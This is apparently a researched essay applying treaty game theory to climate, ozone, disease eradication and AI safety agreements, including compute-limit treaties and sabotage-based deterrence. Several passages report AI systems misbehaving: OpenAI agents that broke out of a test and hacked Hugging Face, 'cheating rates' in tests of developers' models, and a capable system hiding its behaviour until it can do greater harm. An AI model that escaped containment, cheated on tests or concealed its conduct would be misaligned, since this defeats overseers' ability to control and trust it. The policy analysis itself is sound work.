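| Members | Share of full benefit (sum) | Share of full benefit (minimum) | Chance of safety (independent risks) | Points added by the latest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 34.9% | |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 38.4% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 42.2% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 56.2% | 5.1 |
| 9 | 90% | 0% | 82.2% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 90.4% | 8.2 |

Each new member multiplies the chance of safety by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. The last member adds more than twice as much as the first because the chance is already higher when it joins, so a 10 per cent rise is larger. If five of the ten parties join, the chance of safety increases by 38 per cent as much as it would if all ten joined.

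The size of the risks determines which rule this resembles more. The next table again uses ten parties and assumes that joining always removes nine tenths of a party's risk.

| Each party's risk outside and inside the treaty | Points added by the first member | Points added by the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 10% and 1% | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| 50% and 5% | 0.1 | 28.4 |

A treaty can start with whichever parties are willing when the risks are small, and a missing party then reduces the total benefit by little more than the share it would have contributed. When the risks are large, a 68 per cent chance of catastrophe remains even if nine out of ten parties join.

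A partial agreement can also give outsiders a reason to join. With the earlier risks of 10 and 1 per cent, suppose a catastrophe would cost each party 100 units and joining costs it 5. The first party to join would cut its expected loss by only 3.5 units, so it would rather stay out. The fifth would cut its expected loss by 5.1 units, and each later party would save more. Nobody joining and everybody joining are therefore both equilibria, and four founders who accept a small temporary loss can move the group from the first to the second. This works only at intermediate costs. If joining cost 3 units, parties would join without founders. If it cost 9, no party would join out of self-interest, although each would be 46.6 units better off if all ten joined.

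### Why treaties under the sum stay small or ask for little

No court can force a state to join a treaty or remain in it, so a lasting treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett calculated how large such a treaty can be when the outcome depends on countries' total effort in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A year later, he gave a simple numerical version in a report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency.

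In that example ten identical countries cut their pollution. If a country cuts *q* units and all ten together cut *Q*, its payoff is

10*Q* − 0.125*q*²

A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Members of a treaty choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, so each member cuts 40 units times the number of members. In a treaty of three, each member cuts 120 units.

| Members | Cut by each member | Total cut | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider |
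|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 400 | | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 480 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 640 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 880 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 360 | 3,280 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 20,000 | |

A country outside a three-member treaty gets a payoff of 6,200. It would get 5,600 if it joined as the fourth member, so it stays out. A country that left the ten-member treaty would raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600.

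When a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members punish it by cutting less, because a smaller group has less reason to make deep cuts. But as membership grows, this punishment grows more slowly than the savings from leaving. When one of *m* members leaves, the others together cut 40(*m* − 1) units less, and the leaver also cuts 40(*m* − 1) units less. The leaver loses 800(*m* − 1) in benefits and saves 200(*m* − 1)(*m* + 1) in costs. The savings exceed the loss when *m* + 1 is greater than 4, so a country gains by leaving any treaty with more than three members. A treaty of three achieves only 12 per cent of the possible gain.

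Harstad finds the same limit of three in his model, whatever the number of countries, and notes that it doesn't fit the large coalitions that exist. One reason is that the limit depends on the formula. When each further cut does less good than the last, Barrett finds that a self-enforcing treaty can have any number of members, from none to all. But if many countries share the problem, nearly all of them sign only when full cooperation would achieve little more than they would achieve without a treaty.

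Large treaties can also survive if they require less of their members. About 150 countries signed each of the 1992 conventions on climate and biological diversity, and Barrett asked in the same report whether these countries had merely written down what they would have done anyway. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a later chapter, describes a plant protection convention with 31 signatories and fairly weak obligations. The Paris Agreement fits this pattern, since nearly every country is a member and the pledges are modest.

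Weak obligations can be worth accepting to bring more countries into a treaty. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett favours "broad but shallow" treaties over "narrow but deep" ones for climate, because sharing the work among more countries lowers its total cost. In his ten-country example, if all ten countries each cut 80 units instead of the ideal 400, each gets 7,200, which is more than either members or outsiders get from the treaty of three. A shallow treaty is also easier to sustain. A country that abandoned it while the others carried on would gain 200, and the others could wipe out that gain by reducing their own cuts by about 3 per cent. If each country were cutting 400 units, the gain would be 16,200, and the others would have to reduce their cuts by 45 per cent to wipe it out, which would hurt them badly too.

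A treaty is much easier to sustain between two countries than among three. Barrett explains that patient countries can in theory sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. But once someone has cheated, the injured parties may do better by forgiving them and renegotiating, and everyone can foresee this. The threat can remain credible despite this with two countries, but may not with three or more. An AI treaty would therefore be easier to sustain if the United States and China were the only countries that mattered.

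### Weakest-link treaties need the weakest party

Caparrós and Finus studied the same question under the minimum rule, and their results are almost the reverse of Barrett's. Identical parties that trust one another need no treaty. When parties differ, any treaty that raises the level of protection has to include the party that wants the least and require it to provide more than it wants to. Caparrós and Finus prove that, without compensation, no such treaty is stable, because that party would do better outside it.

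If members can pay each other, there is always a stable treaty that raises the level of protection and benefits everyone. Suppose three parties value each unit of protection at 2, 5 and 8, and supplying *q* units costs a party *q*² ÷ 2. These values are also the levels that each party would choose for everyone. Without a treaty, the level is 2. A treaty of all three would choose 5, the average.

| Level the party prefers | Payoff with no treaty | Payoff in the treaty without payments | Payoff if it alone leaves | Payoff in the treaty with payments |
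|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | −2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 14.0 | 27.5 | 21.9 | 22.3 |

The treaty produces 37.5 in total, slightly more than the 36.4 needed to give each party what it could get by leaving. The members can share the surplus so that all three prefer to stay. The keenest party pays about 5.3, nearly all of it to the weakest.

Some kinds of difference between the parties can therefore help. Caparrós and Finus find that treaties tend to be more stable when most parties want little protection and a few want a great deal, though the gains in such cases tend to be small. Two groups of four, with the same costs as before, illustrate this.

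| Preferred levels | Total payoff with no treaty | Total payoff if all four join | Total needed to keep all four from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 10 | 24 | 32 | 24 |
| 2, 10, 10, 10 | 56 | 128 | 141 |

In the group with one keen party, that party pays the others to do more because it knows nobody else will. In the group with three, each keen party would prefer that the other two pay, and a treaty of all four fails even though it would achieve nine times as much.

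The second group can instead rely on a deal between one keen party and the weakest. Together they would choose a level of 6, and the other two parties would match it without signing anything, because they would have preferred a level of 10. This deal between two of the four parties captures 64 of the 72 units of possible gain. Although a weakest-link good needs everyone's effort, the only parties that have to sign are those that would otherwise do too little and one willing to pay them.

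The result depends on outsiders having no reason to do less than the treaty's members, so it would not apply to AI developers who gain a lead over their rivals by skipping precautions. It also assumes that the parties reach the best available equilibrium, which an experiment gives some reason to doubt. *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) describes how players were allowed to form an institution before they contributed. Standard theories predicted that this would lead them to the best outcome, but it did not.

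### Clauses that wait for enough members

Many treaties take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them. This minimum-participation clause protects early joiners from bearing costs alone and can also change what each country gains by staying out. If Barrett's treaty took effect only with all ten members, a country deciding whether to ratify would compare 20,000 with 3,800, and free riding would no longer be possible.

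The clause is weak because members may not want to honour it. If nine countries had ratified and the tenth refused, the nine would get 3,800 each by giving up, but 16,600 each by scrapping the clause and going ahead. Expecting them to go ahead, the tenth could stay out and collect 32,600. The clause is much more believable under a strict minimum rule, since nine parties gain nothing by acting without the tenth.

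A believable clause gives the last party to sign a lot of bargaining power. In Barrett's example, if the treaty really did depend on a tenth signature, that signature would be worth 16,200 to each of the other nine nations, or 145,800 in total. The last country could ask for much of that in return for signing. If all the parties expect this, each has a reason to delay so that it signs last.

The Kyoto Protocol shows how this can happen even when the clause does not require every country to ratify. It needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including enough rich and ex-communist countries to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's CO₂ emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, refused to ratify. Without Russia's 17 per cent, the rest of the group could reach only about 47 per cent, so Russia could decide whether the treaty took effect. It ratified in 2004,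 a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has a stricter clause, under which it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have all ratified it. At the end of 2023, nine of those ratifications were still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, so the treaty was not in force. Most countries have stopped testing anyway, so the clause has mainly delayed the treaty's formal inspections.

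A lower threshold can keep most of the protection while giving no single party a veto. In the example where joining costs 5 units, the treaty could take effect once any five of the ten parties had ratified. Each of the five would then gain about 16 units after costs, and every later party would have its own reason to join. The right threshold is the number of members at which the benefit of joining starts to exceed the cost, which may be far fewer than all the parties.

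### The last country with smallpox

The last party to act has little to bargain with if it badly wants the good itself. This helped the campaign against smallpox.

When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was endemic in about 30 countries. By the end of 1975 health workers had eliminated it from Asia and South America, and the only known cases were in Ethiopia. Travellers then carried it across the border into Somalia, which had more than 3,000 cases in 1977. An outbreak in one of the world's poorest countries could have undone ten years of work everywhere else. Health workers traced and isolated the patients, and the last of them, a hospital cook, fell ill that October.

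Somalia joined the eradication campaign without being compelled by a treaty clause or a threat. It stood to gain from eradication, and outsiders supplied money, vaccine and staff. The campaign depended on work in the places where the disease survived, so a signature from a government that couldn't do that work would have helped very little.

Even smallpox doesn't follow the minimum rule completely. A country that eliminated the disease stopped losing people to it even while cases continued in Somalia, and Britain and the United States ended routine vaccination in the early 1970s, before the last cases. Only the final benefit, a world in which nobody needed the vaccine, depended on every country eliminating the disease. An AI treaty could have the same mixture of benefits. Sharing warnings about a newly discovered attack helps the parties that share them, but eliminating the danger might require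 everyone to take part.

Polio eradication has taken longer than planned because the last places are harder to reach. The campaign began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000, but the wild virus was still circulating in Pakistan and Afghanistan in 2025. Vaccinators there have faced armed attacks and distrust, and their governments could not remove either problem by joining an agreement.

### Who counts as everyone

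A "universal" AI treaty could cover all 193 members of the United Nations or only the states where someone can build a dangerous system. The second group is currently tiny, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models. If the danger is that a developer loses control of such a system, a treaty covering those two countries would address most of the risk.

A treaty to prevent misuse seems to need many more parties, because people anywhere can download an open-weight model. But the number depends on whether the treaty applies before or after release, since one government can stop a company from releasing a model, while controlling its use afterwards takes every government whose citizens have a copy. An agreement among a few states on which models companies may release could therefore prevent as much misuse as a far larger treaty on how people may use them.

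Some countries matter because they can prevent others from building dangerous systems. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that checking compliance will probably require international cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. A treaty open only to UN members would exclude Taiwan, so a treaty with all 193 of them could lack a major chip producer that a five-party treaty includes.

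Scholefield and colleagues review the main proposals for AI treaties published since 2023. Most would regulate any model whose training takes more than a certain number of calculations, so who has to take part depends largely on that threshold. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. The highest would affect a small number of companies with enormous data centres, while the lowest would also cover much smaller developers.

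Thresholds also have to fall as programmers find more efficient methods. If the number of calculations needed for a given ability dropped by two thirds every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 10²⁴ in four years. More developers could then build it, and a complete treaty would need more states.

The proposals differ in how they would assemble their members.

| Form of agreement | Who joins first | How it would grow or deepen |
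|---|---|---|
| UN treaty | As many states as possible | Regular meetings revise the limits |
| Agreement between leading powers | The US and China, with the EU as the next priority | Other states join later |
| Framework convention | Many states, with loose duties at first | Later protocols add stricter duties |
| Certification scheme | States that meet a common standard | Members restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states |
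| Existing organisations | Different states in different groups | Voluntary principles prepare the way for firmer agreements |

A framework convention is broad but shallow by design. The climate convention of 1992 took this form, and Kyoto and Paris followed from it. Supporters of an AI version know that it could stay vague, so they suggest listing the future protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. This would help, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to agree.

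The certification scheme is meant to change the incentive that keeps Barrett's treaties small. A trade agreement, unlike a pollution treaty, can hurt outsiders, and Caparrós and Finus observe that in most models of agreements that do, everyone joins. Certification would attach a trade agreement to a safety agreement. If both the US and China took part, few countries could bear the losses from staying outside, but without them the members might lose more from the restrictions than the outsiders would.

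Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, under which states would pause development of a model if public safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. They conclude that the treaty would have to include the US and China to be effective. Requiring these two countries by name is a minimum-participation condition. It is sensible if they host the systems that matter most, but it gives each of them the bargaining power that Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol.

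### The initiatives of late 2026

No agreement that governments and companies have signed so far meets that condition. On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signers. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the declaration remains open to new signers, which might explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

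The more important names, including the US, China, Google and Meta, are absent from both versions, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign.

The absence of some companies is worrying because careful companies may be the most willing to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, while SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which did not sign, had some of the highest. A company may also stay away for political or commercial reasons. Still, Barrett mentions the possibility that countries sign only agreements to do what they would gladly do alone. If AI companies behave the same way, voluntary agreements will mostly attract the companies whose behavior they change least.

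Developers also commit to little under the Paris Call. They promise to disclose known risks, to support independent testing "where appropriate", and to be able to shut down models within their control. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The agreement is shallow and has few members, but some of its promises don't need many. A warning about a serious incident is useful to each company that receives it, so an alert system among nine companies is worth having even if a tenth stays out. A promise not to build something too dangerous would be worth much less if the tenth company stayed out.

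Britain hopes to involve more of the indispensable states. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal during the British presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The G20 includes the US, China and most of the other countries with significant AI companies, but it works by consensus, so either the US or China could block or weaken the compact. Britain presents itself as what *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls an honest broker, but that role gives it little to offer a country that prefers no deal.

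UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to include every country. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, Al Jazeera reported. A year is very short for negotiations among 193 states, unless they agree only on a framework and leave the details for later.

The proposal with the fewest parties comes from the AI industry. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with labs passing each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but doubted OpenAI's proposed measure of ability.

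Limits of this kind restrain only developers that have reached them, so a treaty can begin with the leaders alone. But the best open-weight models trail the leaders by only four to ten months. If the leaders stopped at a limit for a year and no one else had agreed to it, others would probably pass it within that year.

### Starting small or starting broad

One argument for a small founding group is speed. Two governments can settle the details of an agreement more quickly than 193, and there are fewer of them to hold out for better terms. A small group can also require more of its members, and if risks are independent and fairly large, each country that joins gives the next a stronger incentive to join. An AI treaty would need the right founders, however. Four careful countries with no frontier developers would not give others this incentive, because they have hardly any risk of their own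 to remove.

Supporters of broad participation can reply that the set of dangerous developers will not stay small. States that had no say in the rules may feel little obligation to follow them when their own companies catch up, and in the meantime companies could move there to escape the treaty. Broad participation may also make a treaty more legitimate. Scholefield and colleagues favour sharing the benefits of AI, such as access to technology, to attract states that are behind. This resembles the payments that sustain a weakest-link treaty, except that countries would receive the benefits before they became the weakest link.

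Pursuing a broad treaty could also delay a narrow one. If governments spend several years agreeing on a text, the leading developers may pass the dangerous point before it takes effect. Given how fast AI is advancing, the argument for starting with the US, China and the main chip suppliers seems stronger, as long as other states can join on known terms. The main objection is that the two governments this plan depends on may refuse. Smaller countries could still prepare by agreeing on tests, building alert systems and deciding in advance what they would do with their part of the chip supply chain. That work would be useful even without a treaty, and would shorten the negotiations if Washington and Beijing changed their minds.

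## Enforcement, verification and help for the weakest party

Whatever the treaty, some parties will break it, and how much this matters depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Suppose ten equal parties have joined, and each independently has the same chance of complying. The table shows the average share of the treaty's benefit that remains. The last column uses the earlier example of independent risks, in which a party has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it ignores the treaty and a 1 per cent chance if it complies.

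| Chance that each party complies | Sum | Strict minimum | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 93% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% | 73% |

Under the minimum rule, a single cheat destroys the whole benefit. If developers' risks are independent, however, cheating undermines an AI treaty only slightly more than a climate treaty. The two treaties differ more in how much time others have to respond. When a country secretly burns coal, the harm grows a little each year, so others have time to find out and press it to stop. A developer that secretly builds a dangerous system may cause a catastrophe before anyone notices, and a penalty would then come too late to prevent the harm.

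### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with reluctant and poor countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The damage depends on total emissions, so each country was tempted to free-ride on the others' cuts.

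The Montreal Protocol bans trade in CFCs between members and non-members to deter free riders, so a country outside the treaty loses more suppliers and customers each time another country joins. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) describe a tipping point in membership beyond which every outsider does better by joining. A minimum-participation clause kept the treaty from taking effect below that point. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite a study by Wagner, which found that early adoption by some countries caused others to follow.

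The treaty gave poorer countries about ten extra years to comply, and since 1991 a Multilateral Fund, financed by richer countries, has paid their agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after negotiators had settled on the fund. A trade ban alone would have punished poorer countries without giving their factories the means to convert. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

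### The banned gas that came back

The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing CFCs by 2010. But after 2012, emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, began to rise. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China by combining air measurements with models of how the wind carries pollution. The samples came from South Korea and Japan, so the researchers didn't need China's permission to collect them.

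They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The worldwide increase was 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. In an article for Dialogue Earth, members of the team wrote that the results strongly suggested a violation of the protocol.

Caixin Global (2019) reported that China disputed the evidence. But the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had tested foam from three Chinese companies and found CFC-11 in every sample. The culprits seem to have been factories that preferred a cheap, illegal chemical, so the treaty's penalties for governments that stay outside it did not affect them, and only the Chinese authorities could stop them.

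Production then fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) dates the decline to 2017–2018 and suggests that timely reporting, followed by action from Chinese industry and government, may explain it. Worldwide emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes, or a quarter, between 2018 and 2019.

The damage was small because it builds up slowly. The extra emissions came to between 55,000 and 85,000 tonnes over five years. The world emitted roughly 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year in the late 1980s, so five years of cheating did about as much harm as two or three months at the peak. Some of the harm is still to come, because foam and other products in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more than before 2013, or 16 years' worth at the rate of 7,000 tonnes a year. Even so, Park and his co-authors think the extra emissions have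 not substantially delayed the ozone layer's recovery.

Tracing the emissions to eastern China also depended partly on luck. In *Banned CFC emissions tracked to eastern China* (Morton, 2019), Rigby said that nobody monitors a huge part of the planet, including India, South America and Africa. The rest of the increase was therefore much harder to trace. Without the atmospheric records, he said, scientists would have had no idea that anyone was making the chemical again.

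### What a slow, visible failure would look like in AI

An AI violation would resemble the CFC-11 case if outsiders could detect it while it was still fairly harmless, and if stopping it at that point would remove most of the danger. An example is an undeclared training run that broke a treaty's limit but produced a model no more capable than those already in use. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which satellites, utility records and sales records can reveal.

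Accidents with today's AI systems are another kind of early warning. When OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, others could learn from the failure because the systems were too weak to do worldwide harm. A more capable system might hide its behaviour until it could do far more damage. Small accidents therefore help only if the dangerous failures grow out of them, as severe climate harms grow out of milder ones when greenhouse gases accumulate.

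Some AI violations would leave no such trace. A thief can copy a trained model in hours, and nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A treaty has to prevent these failures because discovering them afterwards would be of little use. The main proposals for AI therefore concentrate on the chips and the training run, whereas climate agreements can measure emissions after they occur.

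### Trade penalties for climate free riders

Montreal's trade ban covered a small group of chemicals, but almost every industry emits CO₂. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, therefore proposes a penalty on all of an outsider's exports to club members. Each member would set a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, such as $25 a tonne, and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

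He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.6 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Total with no tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff on trade | 36.7 | −15.6 | 52.3 |
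| Total with a 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Nordhaus then modelled 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. None joined the club without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. When there was a tariff, participation depended on the carbon price the club required of its members.

| Agreed carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if everyone joins | Tariff needed |
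|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% achieves all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% achieves all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves nearly all |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% doesn't bring everyone in |

At a carbon price of $100, cutting emissions costs so much that most countries would rather pay the tariff. The club then has few members, so its tariff covers little of the world's trade and gives other countries little reason to join. Even with every country in it, the $50 club would cut emissions by less than UNEP's harder pathway requires by 2035. This comparison is rough because Nordhaus used costs and emissions from 2011. Clean energy has since become much cheaper, so the same carbon price would probably cut emissions further today.

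The European Union's border charge has applied since January 2026 to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, and is based on the emissions released in making them. Importers start buying certificates in February 2027 to cover their 2026 imports. The certificate price follows the EU's carbon market, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge rises in stages until 2034, as European factories lose their free emission permits.

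This helps prevent leakage, but it puts little pressure on other governments, because most of a country's emissions don't come from making exports. Nordhaus notes that the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal power stations. Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, calculates that even the best possible border taxes would achieve only 3.4 per cent of what ideal carbon prices worldwide could. Nordhaus's club could achieve 33 to 68 per cent. The EU's deduction does give other governments one incentive to tax carbon themselves, because a country that taxes its own steelworks keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe.

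Both sets of Nordhaus's results assume that outsiders don't retaliate. He wants countries to change trade law to forbid retaliation, but Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that a country facing a tariff would keep a promise not to retaliate. They had groups of five students play a game that included retaliation. In one version, a player's earnings in each round depended on how many of the other four joined.

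| Others who join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player joins | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Player stays out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Without the trade penalty, staying out would always yield 3 more than joining. With the penalty, a player should join if at least three others do. The penalty turns a free-riding problem into an assurance game. A climate club therefore needs the same kind of trust as a weakest-link good, because a player who joins alone earns 2 instead of 17.

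The rules for starting the club made a large difference to its success. When a single player could impose the link between trade and climate, 19 of 20 groups tried it and four of those failed badly. When the link required at least three players to vote for it and bind themselves to contribute, 19 groups again tried it and almost all succeeded. When trade was worth less, all 20 groups tried the link under the first rule, but fewer than half succeeded. Under the second rule, which now required four votes, three quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. These results support the Montreal Protocol's combination of a trade penalty with a minimum number of members.

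### A treaty to stop superintelligence

A tariff would do little to deter a developer that expected superintelligence to make it rich or powerful within a year. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would instead take away the means of building superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would last, perhaps for decades, until people knew how to build superintelligence safely.

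The draft limits the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Exceptions could cover uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft also restricts research that would make general AI cheaper to train or more capable, along with the design of better AI chips.

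Inspectors would check compliance mainly by monitoring hardware. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a declared facility. Owners could keep using existing models there, and inspectors would check, partly with cameras and power meters, that they weren't training new ones. The treaty's technical staff would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would also interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

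Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. The next table extends this to larger clusters, assuming the work divides perfectly among the chips. The leading models of 2025 were trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Could inspectors find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | They wouldn't have to look |
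| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes |

A cheat with 1,000 chips could break the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks. But between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025, so the first violations would produce nothing new. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP with the same chips, the cheat would have to stay hidden for three years. This is the closest AI equivalent to the CFC-11 case, because the limit is far enough below the dangerous level to leave time to discover violations. Inspectors would have to be quicker than the atmospheric scientists, who took about five years to report the new CFC-11 emissions.

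That safety margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, 1,000 chips could do in six weeks what once took them three years. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but it is the hardest part to verify because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a better algorithm without leaving any sign visible to satellites.

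The draft has two other weaknesses. An inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its spies. The draft also concentrates on training, because in August 2025 AI models didn't seem able to do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the leading labs' research, so inspectors would also have to check what existing models are working on, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder.

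Members would not supply AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members, except in rare cases. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members could leave with a year's notice, as they can under the Paris Agreement, but would first have to surrender or disable their large chip clusters. Former members would remain targets if they tried to build superintelligence.

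The treaty would therefore constrain countries that never agreed to it. Scher and colleagues defend this by pointing to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and then tested one. The world has survived these four failures, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive one superintelligence. Their conclusion follows only if a single uncontrolled system would be unstoppable, which remains the most disputed premise of the weakest-link argument.

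### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of force could restrain countries without a treaty. If one country neared superintelligence, its rivals would have good reason to disable the project first, because they would be in danger whether or not that country kept control of the system. If every country expects this, none will try to build superintelligence. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

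Rivals would start with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If this didn't work, they could openly use computer viruses to attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think such projects are hard to defend. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and spies or saboteurs could still get in.

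Under MAIM, any capable rival can stop a project, so enforcement becomes a best-shot good. This removes the need for everyone to take part, but it brings back the unilateralist's curse, because the most alarmed state decides whether to attack. If five states each have an independent 10 per cent chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one will attack it in a given year is 41 per cent.

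Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce such mistakes by having states explain in advance what would provoke each kind of attack. States would also open their data centres to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was following the rules. Building data centres far from cities would limit deaths in an attack. But a state that does all this has accepted much of what a verification treaty would require.

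Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Neither condition is certain to last. *Against racing to AGI* prefers deterrence to a race, but warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to resist hacking and other covert sabotage, their rivals would be left with only missile strikes, and a threat to start a war over a training run is either hard to believe or very dangerous.

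Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined country. Barnett and Scher list American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme among their precedents, yet North Korea has nuclear weapons. Deterrence is also harder to apply to AI, because nuclear deterrence is a response to an unmistakable event. AI improves through many training runs, each only slightly more alarming than the last, so no single run may seem to justify a war.

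MAIM might delay a reckless government project that depended on one huge data centre. It can do little about an open-weight model with copies in a hundred countries. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on other measures for that, such as tracking where chips go and guarding the trained model's files. They also don't expect the standoff to last for decades, so at best it could give time to negotiate something better.

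### Unwilling or unable?

Threats can influence a party that could comply but would rather not. They don't help a party that lacks the money, skill or authority to comply, and may make it less able to. For example, a tariff on a poor country's exports leaves it with less to spend on clean power stations.

| Why a party falls short | What could help | What would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| It can't afford precautions | Paying for them directly | Fines and tariffs |
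| It doesn't know how to make a system safe | Shared methods, tests and expert staff | Threats |
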